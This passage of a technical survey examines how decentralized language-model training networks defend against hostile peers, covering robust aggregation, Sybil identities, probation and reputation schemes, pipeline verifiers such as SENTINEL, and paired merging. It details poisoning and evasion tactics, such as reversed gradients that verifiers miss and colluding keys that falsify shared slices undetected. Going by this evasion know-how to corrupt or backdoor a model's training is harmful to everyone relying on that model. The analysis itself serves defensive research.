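Suppose 19 peers train on news and one trains on chemistry papers. The chemistry peer's update will be unusual, and a robust aggregation rule may discard it. If the rule is loose enough to keep it, a hostile peer can submit a harmful update that is equally far from the rest and have it accepted too.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe a limit on what any method can achieve here. The remaining error is at least proportional to

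(f / n) × G²

where G² measures how much honest peers' gradients differ because of their data. More training doesn't remove this error. Karimireddy and colleagues' momentum doesn't either, because it averages out random differences and not permanent ones.

Allouah and colleagues get close to the limit by replacing each update, before combining them, with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. In the opening example, this turns all four honest values into 1.0 and the hostile one into about −24. A standard robust rule can then reject the outlier more easily. The method outperformed earlier ones in tests on small image collections, but like Krum, it needs the distance between every pair of updates.

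Covenant-72B and Templar-1B avoid most of this problem by assigning all peers text from the same collection. This works less well the more freely peers choose extra data. In a pipeline like the one Avraham and colleagues built, a robust rule could compare only peers that hold the same part of the model.

### A peer-to-peer protocol with checks and bans

All the rules so far assume that somebody trustworthy does the combining. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, remove that assumption by dividing the job among the peers. One training step works as follows:

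1. Each peer computes a gradient on data that a public random seed determines. It splits the gradient into n parts and publishes a hash of each.
2. It sends the first part to peer 1, the second to peer 2, and so on. Each peer merges the parts it receives by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result, and returns the result to everyone.
3. The peers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. They use it to test whether everyone merged correctly.
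4. The same number selects some peers as validators and assigns each of them another peer to check. A validator repeats that peer's gradient calculation instead of computing its own next gradient.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the peers repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the accused peer if the report is right and the validator if it is false.

Dividing the work among n peers means each one sends and receives about one full gradient's worth of data per step, however large n is, whereas a central server would have to receive n gradients. The hashes and other checks add only small messages, and their number grows with n².

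The test in step 3 relies on the clipped pulls cancelling out once centred clipping has settled on a result. In the opening example, the honest pulls on the final value of 0.875 add up to 0.5 and the hostile one is −0.5. If a dishonest peer had returned 0.5 instead, the pulls would add up to 1.4. Real updates have millions of entries, so each peer measures its pull along one random direction and publishes that single number, and the published numbers must add up to zero.

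A peer might also refuse to send data, which is hard to prove to others. The peer that should have received the data can have both itself and the sender removed. Hostile peers could abuse this, but each such removal takes out at least one hostile peer and at most one honest peer. If 7 of 16 peers are hostile, one removal that takes out one of each leaves 6 of 14, a slightly smaller share.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol with close to half the peers hostile. These are the results with the stronger of two clipping settings:

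| Model | Peers | Hostile | Validators per step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 16 | 7 | 1 | Recovered from every attack except *A Little Is Enough* |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 7 | 2 | Recovered from every attack |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 3 | 1 | Recovered from every attack |
| ALBERT-large, a language model | 16 | 7 | 1 | Recovered from all three attacks tested |
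| ALBERT-large | 64 | 31 | 4 | Banned all 31 within 100–150 steps and caught up with an undisturbed run after about 150 |

In the image tests, the attackers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step, and the peers usually banned all of them within another 150 steps. Attackers who attacked only every tenth step stayed longer but did less harm at any one time, and one validator was enough to defend against them. The older robust rules failed against most of the attacks, and the coordinate-wise median didn't train the classifier properly even when there was no attack.

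The overhead was moderate. When two of 16 peers act as validators, checking takes an eighth of the computing power. Centred clipping added less than 4% to the time per step for ALBERT-large on 16 machines, even during an attack.

The language-model results are less complete than the image results. Gorbunov and colleagues didn't try the small-deviation attacks on ALBERT-large, because the attackers would have had to exchange extra data at every step. They also ran each attack only once, with 64 machines. ALBERT-large has about 18 million parameters, so Covenant-72B is about 4,000 times larger.

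The protocol would need changes before a network like Covenant-72B could use it. Validators compare hashes, so an honest peer whose chip rounds differently would fail the check. All 16 machines in the first language-model test used the same type of chip. A Covenant-72B validator would also have to repeat 30 training steps instead of computing one gradient, and a single accusation would make every peer repeat them.

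Bans have little effect if a banned operator can return at once under a new key, so Gorbunov and colleagues also propose a probation period for newcomers.

### What the large open runs do

Templar-1B and Covenant-72B use much simpler protection. Lidin and colleagues argue that many of the more sophisticated methods add significant overhead or slow down training.

In Templar-1B, the software divides each compressed update q by its own length, averages the results, and keeps only the sign of each entry:

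merged update = sign(average of qₖ / ‖qₖ‖)

A peer that multiplies its update by a thousand gains nothing, because the division cancels the multiplication. Keeping only the signs also limits how far any parameter can move in one round. Lidin and colleagues say that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers and did no harm in a simulation where every peer cooperated, but they give no figures for the reduction.

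Taking the sign also lets a small hostile contribution turn an entry's update from a full step up into a full step down when the honest contributions nearly cancel.

Covenant-72B scales updates relative to their median length instead of using signs, so that no single participant can dominate the average. In the opening example, the lengths are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100, with a median of 1.0. Scaling −100 down to −1 changes the average from −19.2 to 0.6. The parameter then moves in the right direction, but 40% less than the honest peers intended. The median length is hard to manipulate as long as fewer than half of the updates are hostile.

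Both methods limit an update's size but not its direction, and a hostile minority can exploit this. Honest updates contain a shared direction plus a lot of noise that differs from peer to peer. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part makes up 0.32 of each honest update's length. A hostile peer can point its entire update in the opposite direction, which cancels out about three honest peers. Five hostile peers out of 20 could then reverse the merged update, since 15 × 0.32 is less than 5. The noisier the honest updates are, the fewer hostile peers it takes.

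A limit on an update's total length also allows a large change to a few parameters. Baruch and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of Krum. Templar-1B's use of signs prevents this, but scaling updates to the median length is not enough on its own.

Gauntlet relies on its loss tests to check an update's direction. These tests should work well against crude sabotage, except in the rounds before the validator tests the sender. They work less well against an update that is mostly honest training with a small bias added, because such an update has a normal length and still lowers the loss. The Covenant-72B run didn't include a controlled attack, so it can't show how far such a bias could build up over 6,200 rounds.

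### Robust rules and compressed updates

Compression would complicate replacing Covenant-72B's average with one of the robust rules. Each peer sends only the 64 largest entries out of every 4,096, or 1.6%, and the rest count as zero. If 20 peers chose their entries independently, an average of 0.3 peers would send any given entry, so the median would be zero almost everywhere and nearly the whole update would be lost. Real peers' choices probably overlap more, but an entry's median would still be zero unless more than half of the peers chose it.

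Krum could also fail when honest updates have few entries in common, by favouring a lazy peer that sends only zeros. The squared distance between two such honest updates is about twice their squared length, but the squared distance from either one to an all-zero update is only half that.

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) deals with the mismatch by having the server choose which entries all peers send in each round, so the trimmed mean can compare peers' values for the same entries. But the server's choice can't match every peer's largest entries, which Covenant-72B's compression is designed to keep. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) instead extends the momentum approach to compressed updates.

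There is still little evidence from language-model pre-training. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) reports one of the closest tests, using Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across its different directions. The researchers trained a 38-million-parameter model on simple children's stories for 1,200 rounds, with seven honest peers and two that were either harmless or hostile. They combined updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

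The table gives the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it chooses between when it predicts the next byte of text. Lower is better.

| Optimiser | No attack | Updates pushed in a harmful direction | Reversed updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.876 |
| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.358 | 2.315 |

Neither attack raised perplexity by more than about 4%. Muon did better mainly because it trains better in general, since the harmful push did almost as much relative damage to it as to AdamW. The result is encouraging for robust aggregation, but the model tested is about 1,900 times smaller than Covenant-72B.

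## One operator behind many identities

Robust merging rules only work while hostile updates are in the minority, but a hostile operator can register as many keys as it likes unless something limits it. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, gave the problem its name and showed how hard it is to solve. If no trusted authority certifies identities, strangers on a network can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving many puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved that such tests have four weaknesses:

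- An operator with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass any number of them, because it can reuse its resources each time.
- If existing members can vouch for newcomers, attackers who control enough members can admit unlimited fakes.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even one weak machine can collect vouchers from separate groups. With 100 honest members and a requirement of five vouchers, it can obtain 20 identities.

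Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically meet the conditions for ruling out fake identities. These conditions include nearly equal resources for all participants and simultaneous tests across the whole system.

Training can itself serve as a resource test. Covenant-72B's peers all work in the same 20-minute window each round, so an operator can't reuse a machine's time for a second full workload. But this limits the number of keys an operator can run only if validators can tell that each update took separate work, and they can't reliably tell that from Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text.

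Fake identities weaken every safeguard that counts participants. Suppose a network has 20 honest peers and one hostile operator:

| Safeguard | Operator holds 1 of 21 keys | Operator holds 20 of 40 keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two random peers do each job and a referee settles disputes | It never controls both copies | It controls both copies of 24% of jobs |
| Three random auditors vote on each job | It never has a majority | It has a majority on half of the panels |
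| The network merges updates by their median | The guarantee holds | There is no guarantee |
| The network bans a key caught cheating | The operator has to register again | The operator still has 19 keys |

The operator may be running the same single machine in both columns. Payment rules that count participants have the same problem. Under the Shapley value, for example, an operator earns more by registering duplicates.

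### A majority of what?

Networks therefore try to count something an operator can't create for free. *BitTensor* (2020), the original design paper for Bittensor, weights participants' judgments by their stake, so someone with 100 tokens has the same total influence whether they hold them under one key or ten.

An outsider who wants half of the stake must add as much as everyone else has staked. Someone who already holds 30% needs to add only 40% of the current total, which would bring them to 70 out of 140, or half. Buying tokens from existing stakers would be cheaper still, because each purchase also reduces the other side's stake. A validator can also gain votes without buying tokens by persuading other people to stake with it. *BitTensor* pays out new stake according to participants' rankings, so a group that controls the rankings can use them to acquire more stake.

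If influence depends on computing power, the attacker has to supply machines. Covenant-72B merged at most 20 updates per round, so a majority would take 11 peers. Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight B200 chips, so the attacker would need at least 88. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, 88 chips would cost about $350 an hour, or $760,000 for the whole run. An attacker who needed a majority for only a few rounds would pay much less, although its peers would first have to earn high enough scores. The cost falls further if the network accepts one machine's work under several keys.

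A third option is to limit registrations. Bittensor charges a fee to register a key on a subnet, and each subnet has a limited number of slots. When the slots are full, a newcomer replaces a participant with low rewards. An operator therefore has to pay the fee for each identity and do enough work to keep it off the bottom of the ranking.

Suppose a subnet has 200 slots and charges $100 for each. Taking a majority of 101 slots would cost $10,100, or more if the fee rises with demand. Idle keys would lose their slots first, so the attacker would also have to outperform some honest peers. The fee stops a cheat only if it exceeds what a fake key can earn before removal. If a copier's key earns $5 a day and lasts 30 days, the fee has to exceed $150. Limited slots can also hurt honest peers, because an operator who fills many of them with mediocre but adequate work may push out a newcomer with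 one slow machine.

| What the network counts | What a majority takes | What the attacker can recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stake | As much stake as all other holders combined | The tokens, at whatever they are then worth |
| Computing power | For Covenant-72B's merge, 11 peers with 88 B200 chips, if each key needs separate work | Owned chips, but not rent |
| Registration slots | More than half of the slots, with scores good enough to keep them | None of the fees |

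All three attackers can also collect rewards for as long as their work passes verification. These assumptions differ, so a network that is safe under one may not be safe under another.

### When splitting pays

Even an honest operator may gain by splitting its hardware among several keys. Suppose a peer's score grows as its computing power to the power a, and its pay grows as its score to the power c. A peer with computing power C then earns an amount proportional to C^(ac). If the operator divides the same hardware equally among k keys, it earns

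k × (C/k)^(ac) = k^(1 − ac) × C^(ac)

Splitting therefore multiplies the operator's pay by k^(1 − ac). This raises the pay when ac is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ac is exactly 1, and lowers it when ac is above 1.

Gauntlet squares scores, so c = 2 and the break-even point is a = 1/2. At that point, doubling a peer's computing power raises its score by 41%. If doubling raises the score by less, the operator earns more by using more keys. The table shows how splitting hardware among ten keys changes an operator's pay.

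| a | Gain in score from doubling computing power | Pay if c = 1 | Pay if c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | Unchanged | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.2 times | Unchanged |
| 0.3 | 23% | 5.0 times | 2.5 times |

Lidin and colleagues don't report a value for a. Their three-peer simulation shows that extra work raises a peer's rating, but it doesn't show that the increase is large enough. Adding more text to a single update also tends to help less as the amount grows, so a may be above 1/2 for small peers and below it for large ones.

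The formula assumes that the operator is too small to affect the total that all peers share. It also omits the lowest score, which Gauntlet subtracts from each score before squaring. Suppose one key with all the hardware scores 4, two keys with half each score 3, and the lowest score is 2. Splitting would raise the operator's pay from 16 to 18 without the subtraction, but cuts it from 4 to 2 with the subtraction. Gauntlet therefore discourages splitting more than the formula suggests, unless the weaker keys become the new minimum.

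Registration fees also discourage operators from running many keys. If a = 0.3 and one key earns $1,000 before removal, ten keys on the same hardware would together earn about $2,510. The nine extra registrations are worth buying only if each costs less than $168.

A network could raise c to make splitting unprofitable even at low values of a. But it can't distinguish one operator with ten keys from ten separate operators, so any rule that penalises the single operator also penalises the ten. When ac is above 1, small operators earn less per chip than large ones and have a reason to pool their machines under one key. Only ac = 1 is neutral, and a network can't keep ac at 1 if a changes with the size of the peer or the stage of training.

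Squaring also affects only pay, not influence over the model. The top 15 peers in Templar-1B had equal weight in the merge, so an operator running five of them would have controlled a third of the update. A saboteur might accept lower pay for that much control.

### Looking for fakes that resemble one another

Another approach is to look for keys that behave alike. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, developed a method called FoolsGold for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without revealing their data. It works as follows:

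1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between every pair of these totals.
3. It reduces the weight of participants whose totals closely match someone else's, with a correction to protect honest ones that happen to resemble a fake.

In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest participants each held images of one digit. Two fake participants trained on 1s labelled as 7s, and when everyone's updates were simply averaged, the model misread 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped the same attack even with 990 fakes against the ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, whose updates matched no one else's.

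Fung and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, FoolsGold. One fake identity added random noise to its update and another subtracted the same noise, so the updates looked different but the noise cancelled out when they were merged. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer. They concede that an informed attacker with enough fake identities can still evade detection.

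FoolsGold also needs a server that sees every update. In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) found that FoolsGold defended poorly when participants saw only their neighbours' models. They also point out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. That would matter little for Covenant-72B, which merged 20 updates per round.

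### The health-records study

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared FoolsGold with robust merging rules as the share of fake identities grew. They divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. The fakes joined from round 10 of 50. The researchers gave the robust rules the number of fakes, which wouldn't be known in a real network.

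The main measure is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and an undisturbed model scored between about 0.87 and 0.89. When a third of the participants were fake and sent identical random updates, the median still scored 0.892. When 50% or 60% were fake, the median, trimmed mean and Krum all failed, while FoolsGold stayed at 0.888.

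The results at 50% depended heavily on what the fakes sent:

| What the fakes sent | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical random updates | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| The same updates with a little noise added to each | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| The same updates with strong noise | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed |
| Updates from training on reversed labels | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.892 |

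Strong noise defeated FoolsGold even when only a third of the participants were fake, reducing FoolsGold's score to 0.464. The noise made the fakes' updates less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which shared real medical patterns. FoolsGold therefore penalised the hospitals for their similarity, and by round 26 the fakes had all the weight. Krum failed against identical fakes but withstood noisy ones because they no longer formed a tight cluster. No single noise level defeated every rule, but an attacker who knows the rule can choose a level that defeats it, and open networks generally publish their rules.

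The model has only 4,225 parameters, about 17 million times fewer than Covenant-72B, so the scores and noise levels are weak evidence about large language models. The robust rules should still fail at 50% in larger models, because that failure follows from their mathematics. FoolsGold's weakness should carry over too, since attackers of any model can make their updates less alike. It might be worse in an open training network, where honest peers draw on the same collection of text and their updates are likely to be more alike than those from different hospitals.

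Covenant-72B also had loss tests, which would probably reject random updates no matter how many keys sent them. Nobody has published an experiment at that scale in which most participants are fake identities that train mostly honestly but add a small bias to their updates.

### Probation for newcomers

Gorbunov and colleagues proposed a probation period for their peer-to-peer protocol that requires computing work from each new identity. A newcomer calculates gradients and undergoes the protocol's usual random checks, but the other peers don't merge its work or let it act as a validator. After T approved checks, the newcomer becomes trusted. A single missing or wrong result gets it banned, even after it has become trusted.

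Splitting one machine between two keys backfires under this rule. If the machine works for key A with probability p and for key B the rest of the time, the expected number of keys that become trusted is

p^T + (1 − p)^T

When T = 10, a machine that splits its work evenly between two keys gets an average of about 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one for a machine that works for a single key throughout. When the work is split, the chance that both keys become trusted is about one in a million.

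The number of newcomers on probation can't exceed half the number of trusted peers, and any other newcomers wait in a queue. With 16 trusted peers, at most eight newcomers can be on probation at once. The limit stops an attacker from flooding the network with keys that need checking.

Probation should last long enough for the model to recover from an attack before banned attackers can return. In the experiments, 10% of total training time was more than three times the longest recovery. In Covenant-72B, 10% would be about nine days. At $4 per chip per hour, each newcomer, honest or not, would spend about $7,000 on work that the network didn't use.

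Gorbunov and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and their convergence proofs don't cover it. It assumes that the attackers' share of the computing power is at least a small margin below half, because hostile validators can approve one another without doing the checks and use the time they save to run more identities. The rule also relies on being able to repeat each peer's work exactly. A patient attacker can still work honestly, attack, get banned and start again under a new key.

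### Reputation instead of a fixed probation

A network can also let a participant's influence grow with its record. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each participant's reputation is roughly the share of its recent rounds in which its update improved the model. Newcomers start with a reputation of 0.5. The system uses reputation to choose participants, weight their updates and count their votes on whether to accept a new model.

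The researchers used an image classifier to test the voting with 1,000 honest participants and 300 fake ones. Weighting votes by reputation led to the right decision 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for requiring each new identity to solve a computational puzzle and 47.6% for weighting votes by a fixed stake.

The comparison overstates the advantage of reputation because the puzzle was very easy. It took five seconds of processor time, so one processor could create all 300 fakes in 25 minutes. The starting reputation of 0.5 is also fairly high. If honest participants average 0.85, the 300 fakes have 15% of the total reputation, compared with 23% of the identities. New identities must also wait 100 cycles before they can take part in the most important votes, which may account for some of the protection.

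Jia, Xu and colleagues didn't analyse attackers who first build up a good reputation. Under their formula, old results lose 5% of their weight each round, so a participant with a perfect record would need about 14 bad rounds in a row for its score to fall back to 0.5, even if evaluators recognised every one. Templar-1B's peers exploited the same weakness when they earned high scores and then stopped working.

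### Checking who is behind a key

Douceur's result leaves open the direct remedy, a trusted authority that certifies identities. Tertulino and colleagues tested it by giving each hospital a credential signed by a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board. A program on a blockchain accepted updates only from credential holders and rejected all 15,785 attempts by fake identities. The model performed as if there had been no attack, and the check added about 1% to training time on a local test network. The researchers estimate that a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 in fees on Ethereum, or 14 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it.

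A hospital with a valid credential can still act dishonestly. When the two largest hospitals trained on reversed labels, the average score fell to 0.411 under plain averaging. Combining the credential check with the median kept it at 0.893, because the check ensured that the two hospitals were a minority. Tertulino and colleagues recommend using both. The scheme still depends on the issuer, since a careless or corrupt one could certify hospitals that don't exist.

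Hospitals already have licences, but contributors to an open training network may be anyone with suitable hardware. Proof of personhood is meant to fill that gap by giving each person one credential, for example after an in-person meeting or a biometric scan. Cryptography could then let someone prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. One credential per person would make it much harder to create thousands of fake identities, but an attacker could still pay people to register or lend their credentials. The scheme also doesn't limit how much hardware each person can use, so one person could legitimately control most of a network's computing power under a single key.

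Any such system gives up some openness. The issuer has to decide who qualifies, and people it rejects or can't reach can't join. If the issuer can revoke credentials, it can also exclude existing contributors, much as the Authorizer could in Pluralis-8B. Recording legal names would also end pseudonymous participation. Invitation-only admission is a milder barrier, but Werthenbach and Pouwelse warn that it can slow a network's growth.

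## Sabotage when the model is split among peers

Krum, the median and FoolsGold all compare peers' updates to the same parameters, so in a pipeline they can help only when peers in the same stage average their copies of those parameters. But most of the traffic runs between stages. On the forward pass, each peer sends its activations, the intermediate results of its layers, to the next stage. On the backward pass, it sends back activation gradients, which show how small changes in the previous stage's activations would affect the loss. Normally, no other peer computes the same activations, so there are no other results to compare them with.

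Errors also spread from one stage to the next. If a hostile peer in stage 3 slightly distorts its activations, peers in later stages compute correctly on wrong input, and their layers may amplify the distortion until the output of stage 7 looks abnormal. A simple check would then flag an honest peer in stage 7. *SENTINEL*, the 2026 paper from Pluralis on verifying pipelines, calls this the cascading effect. Distorted activations affect every later stage in the forward pass and every stage in the backward pass, while distorted gradients affect only the earlier stages.

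The obvious defence is to have two peers do every job, but this halves the speed of training. Random spot checks need less computation, but some attacks ruin a run within a few steps, probably before anyone checks the attacker.

### How SENTINEL checks the traffic

*SENTINEL* routes all activations and gradients through trusted verifier nodes between the stages. The verifiers don't repeat any peer's work. They look for signals that differ too much from what the stage normally produces:

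1. For the first 1,000 steps, only honest peers take part. Each verifier builds a running average of the signals from its stage. In most tests, the old average kept a weight of 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients at each step.
2. The verifier then measures how far each new signal is from this average in four ways. It uses the mean absolute difference, the Euclidean distance after rescaling, the share of entries with the opposite sign, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along random directions.
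3. It compares each distance with those from about the last 100 steps and flags the peer if, for any of the four measures, |distance − median| ≥ k × (upper quartile − lower quartile). The verifier adjusts k, conventionally 1.5, to keep false alarms rare. If the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, the median is 1.0 and k is 1.5, it flags any distance of 0.7 or less, or 1.3 or more.
4. When a verifier flags a peer's activations, it tells later verifiers to mark any anomalies in the same batch as tainted, so they don't accuse honest peers. On the way back, the verifiers replace the batch's gradients with their stored averages.
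5. Each flag counts as one violation, and five lead to a ban. A peer more than 100 times over the threshold is out at once. After 100 clean steps in a row, the verifier removes one violation.

The last rule protects honest peers from bans over occasional odd results. It also lets a cheating peer send a mildly bad signal about once every hundred steps without reaching five violations, but a lazy peer would save only about 1% of its work that way.

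Without the running average, the verifiers compared signals only with the current step's mean. Of the peers they then flagged, 77% were honest, and the loss ended at 6.25 instead of 3.83. The four distances worked better together than any one alone.

### What the verifiers caught and missed

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps, with 16 stages and eight peers in each. In each stage open to attack, two peers were hostile. The table shows some results on C4, a collection of web text. The detection score, F1, is high only if the verifiers catch most hostile peers and accuse few honest ones.

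| What hostile peers sent | Detection score | Final loss with verifiers | Final loss without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing hostile | Not applicable | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations of all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations replaced by subtle noise | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Random gradients | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients replaced by subtle noise | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
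| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Across more than 75 attack settings, the most damaging attacks were generally the easiest to detect. *SENTINEL* concludes that the attacks it misses have a negligible effect on training, which seems to understate the harm. The gradient attacks that went entirely undetected on C4 raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17, which is small compared with a collapse but makes perplexity 8–19% higher. The undetected peers would also still be paid.

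Reversed gradients probably escape detection because gradients from different batches point in different directions and nearly cancel out in the running average. If the average for some entry is 0.01 and the honest value is 1, the honest value is 0.99 from the average and the reversed value is 1.01 from it. Oddly, flipping 1% of the signs did more harm than reversing them all. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences between attacks may not mean much.

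The paper also proves that peers who stay below a fixed threshold can shift training only by a limited amount. This limit grows with the threshold and with how much later stages amplify errors. If each of ten later stages amplified an error by 20%, the final error would be about six times as large. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the damage is small, and early stages need the strictest thresholds.

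In a harder test, three of every eight peers in the open stages were hostile and used a mixture of attacks. On C4, the reported percentages correspond to catching 36 of 39 hostile peers and wrongly flagging seven honest ones, more than a tenth of the honest peers in those stages. The final loss was only 0.01 above normal, but that many false flags would be a serious problem if banned peers also lost their stakes.

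Performance was less even in larger tests:

- With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 peers, the verifiers caught 69% of the hostile peers, and the loss ended at 3.71 instead of 3.67.
- With 256 peers and the smaller model, they caught only 26% of peers that added noise to their activations.
- With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they missed that attack entirely. When hostile peers sent old activations, the verifiers caught them all, but five of every eight peers they flagged were honest.

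The researchers did little retuning for the last two tests. A live network would need to set its thresholds for each new model before it knew which attacks to expect.

The most realistic test used 128 separate cloud machines. As in Pluralis's live runs, coordinating programs called trainers sent each batch to whichever peers were available. This keeps machines busy, but it lets a hostile peer affect batches from every trainer. If the peer goes undetected for long enough, it can distort all the trainers' running averages and make a whole stage of honest peers look hostile. In this test, which lasted only 2,500 steps, the verifiers caught two-thirds of the hostile peers in a mixed attack without flagging any honest ones. Training continued, whereas the same attack disrupted an unprotected run.

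The researchers also tried an attacker that knew the method, kept its own running average and gradually pushed its signals towards a chosen target. The verifiers caught every such peer. But that is only one strategy, and anyone who has read the results could send reversed gradients instead. *SENTINEL* is designed to stop disruption and doesn't cover backdoors. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors from a middle stage in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*.

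### Which assumptions an open network can meet

The verifiers have to be trustworthy, because a dishonest one could alter an honest peer's output and then report that peer for it. An organiser can afford to run them because they need no graphics chips. For a 4-billion-parameter model, *SENTINEL* estimates about $0.15 an hour for each trainer that doubles as a verifier, compared with $1.21 for a peer's machine. Volunteers could do the job only with further safeguards, which the researchers leave to future work.

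The experiments also reserved the first stage and the last two for honest peers, because peers there handle the raw text and compute the loss, so they could corrupt the training at its source. Pluralis-8B had a similar restriction, and the company's machines also did all the averaging within stages. Contributors only sent in their parameters and received the results. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized". The average gives more weight to contributors that have processed more text, but each contributor's own software keeps that count, so someone who got altered software past the admission check might be able to claim more weight.

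The organiser can easily arrange an honest warm-up by training alone before admitting anyone, but this requires enough hardware to hold at least one copy of the whole model.

The hardest condition to meet is that fewer than half of the peers in every stage are hostile. An open network can't check this, because one operator may hold many keys. Meeting the condition also takes many more peers than it would in data parallelism. If a quarter of all peers are hostile and the network assigns peers at random to 13 open stages of eight peers each, the chance that at least one stage is half or more hostile is about 79%. If 10% are hostile, the chance is still about 6%. With 50 peers per stage and a quarter of them hostile overall, the chance drops well below 1%. The main experiments avoided this problem by placing a fixed number of hostile peers in each open stage.

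*SENTINEL* gives a formula for how many hostile peers random assignment can safely handle:

b ≤ dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

Here b is the number of hostile peers, d the number of peers per stage, p the number of stages and ε the accepted chance of failure. For the main experiment's 16 stages of eight peers and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is about −13, so the formula gives no guarantee. The bound is cautious, but it shows that stages of eight are too small.

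Assignment may not be random either. In Pluralis-8B, the Authorizer sent newcomers to stages that were short of capacity. An attacker could wait until one stage was short and then register many keys at once. A hostile majority that attacked together would also benefit because, when verifiers flag more than half of a stage, they treat this as a change in the training data, clear the flags and adapt their averages to the new signals.

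### IOTA's paired merging

Peers in the same stage still have to merge their copies of it. In Pluralis-8B, machines that Pluralis trusted did the merging, whereas in IOTA's design the peers do it themselves, and do all of it twice.

In the usual peer-to-peer method, which Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol also uses, each peer merges one slice for everyone. If a peer drops out, nobody merges its slice. This was a problem in Node-0, Pluralis's earlier run. Snewin reports that some peers there managed to average with only 10% of the others. A dishonest peer can also return a false result for its slice.

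Quinque and colleagues instead create one slice for every pair of peers and assign it to both. With 50 peers in a layer, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 slices, and each peer has 49 of them, one shared with each other peer. Each peer uploads its parameters, downloads everyone's version of its assigned slices, averages the versions of each slice and uploads the results. Both members of a pair start from the same numbers and do the same arithmetic, so their results should match if they add in the same order. A mismatch means that at least one of them made an error or cheated.

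A slice is lost only if both of its peers fail. If k of N peers fail, the share of slices that survives is

1 − k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Quinque and colleagues print the formula inverted, so theirs gives the share of slices lost. With 50 peers (N) and five failures (k), the failed peers form 10 pairs, so 10 of the 1,225 slices are lost and 99.2% survive. Without pairing, five failures would lose 10% of the slices. Quinque and colleagues expect training to continue normally if about 90% of the parameters merge successfully. By the corrected formula, up to 16 of the 50 peers could fail before the surviving share dropped below 90%.

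Each peer transfers a little over four times the size of its layer per merge, compared with about three times without pairing. The extra third is a modest increase in exchange for a second copy of every result, although transfers are already slow on home connections.

### When liars disagree and when they agree

The pattern of mismatches may show which peers lied, though a single mismatch doesn't. In a demonstration with 50 peers, ten of them deceptive, Quinque and colleagues plotted which pairs agreed, and the ten stood out clearly. If every deceptive peer sends a different false result for each of its slices, each one disagrees with all 49 other peers, while an honest peer disagrees only with the ten deceptive ones.

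A careful liar would avoid this pattern by falsifying only the slice it shares with one honest peer. Each would then have one mismatch, and the records would look the same whichever peer had lied. A validator with access to the uploads could identify the liar by merging that slice again, which is less than a thousandth of the full merge. Without such a check, the network would have to ignore the mismatch or remove both peers, as Gorbunov and colleagues allow when a peer withholds data. But if new keys are cheap, an attacker can keep giving them up to get honest peers removed.

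Two liars who share a slice can also submit the same false result, which produces no mismatch. Ten colluding peers out of 50 can set 45 slices, or 3.7% of the layer's parameters, to anything they like. With 20 colluders, the share rises to 15.5%. The comparison never exposes colluders who merge all their other slices honestly. If 30 of the 50 collude and give matching false results on every slice, each liar disagrees with 20 peers and each honest peer with 30, so the honest peers look worse.

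Quinque and colleagues argue that peers can't collude because each sees only its own assignments. That restriction doesn't stop one operator with several keys, who can compare two keys' assignments and find the slice they share. A trusted validator that repeats randomly chosen merges would be a better safeguard. If 3.7% of the 1,225 slices were false, re-merging 80 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false slice. If the colluders falsified only one slice, the chance would be less than 7%.

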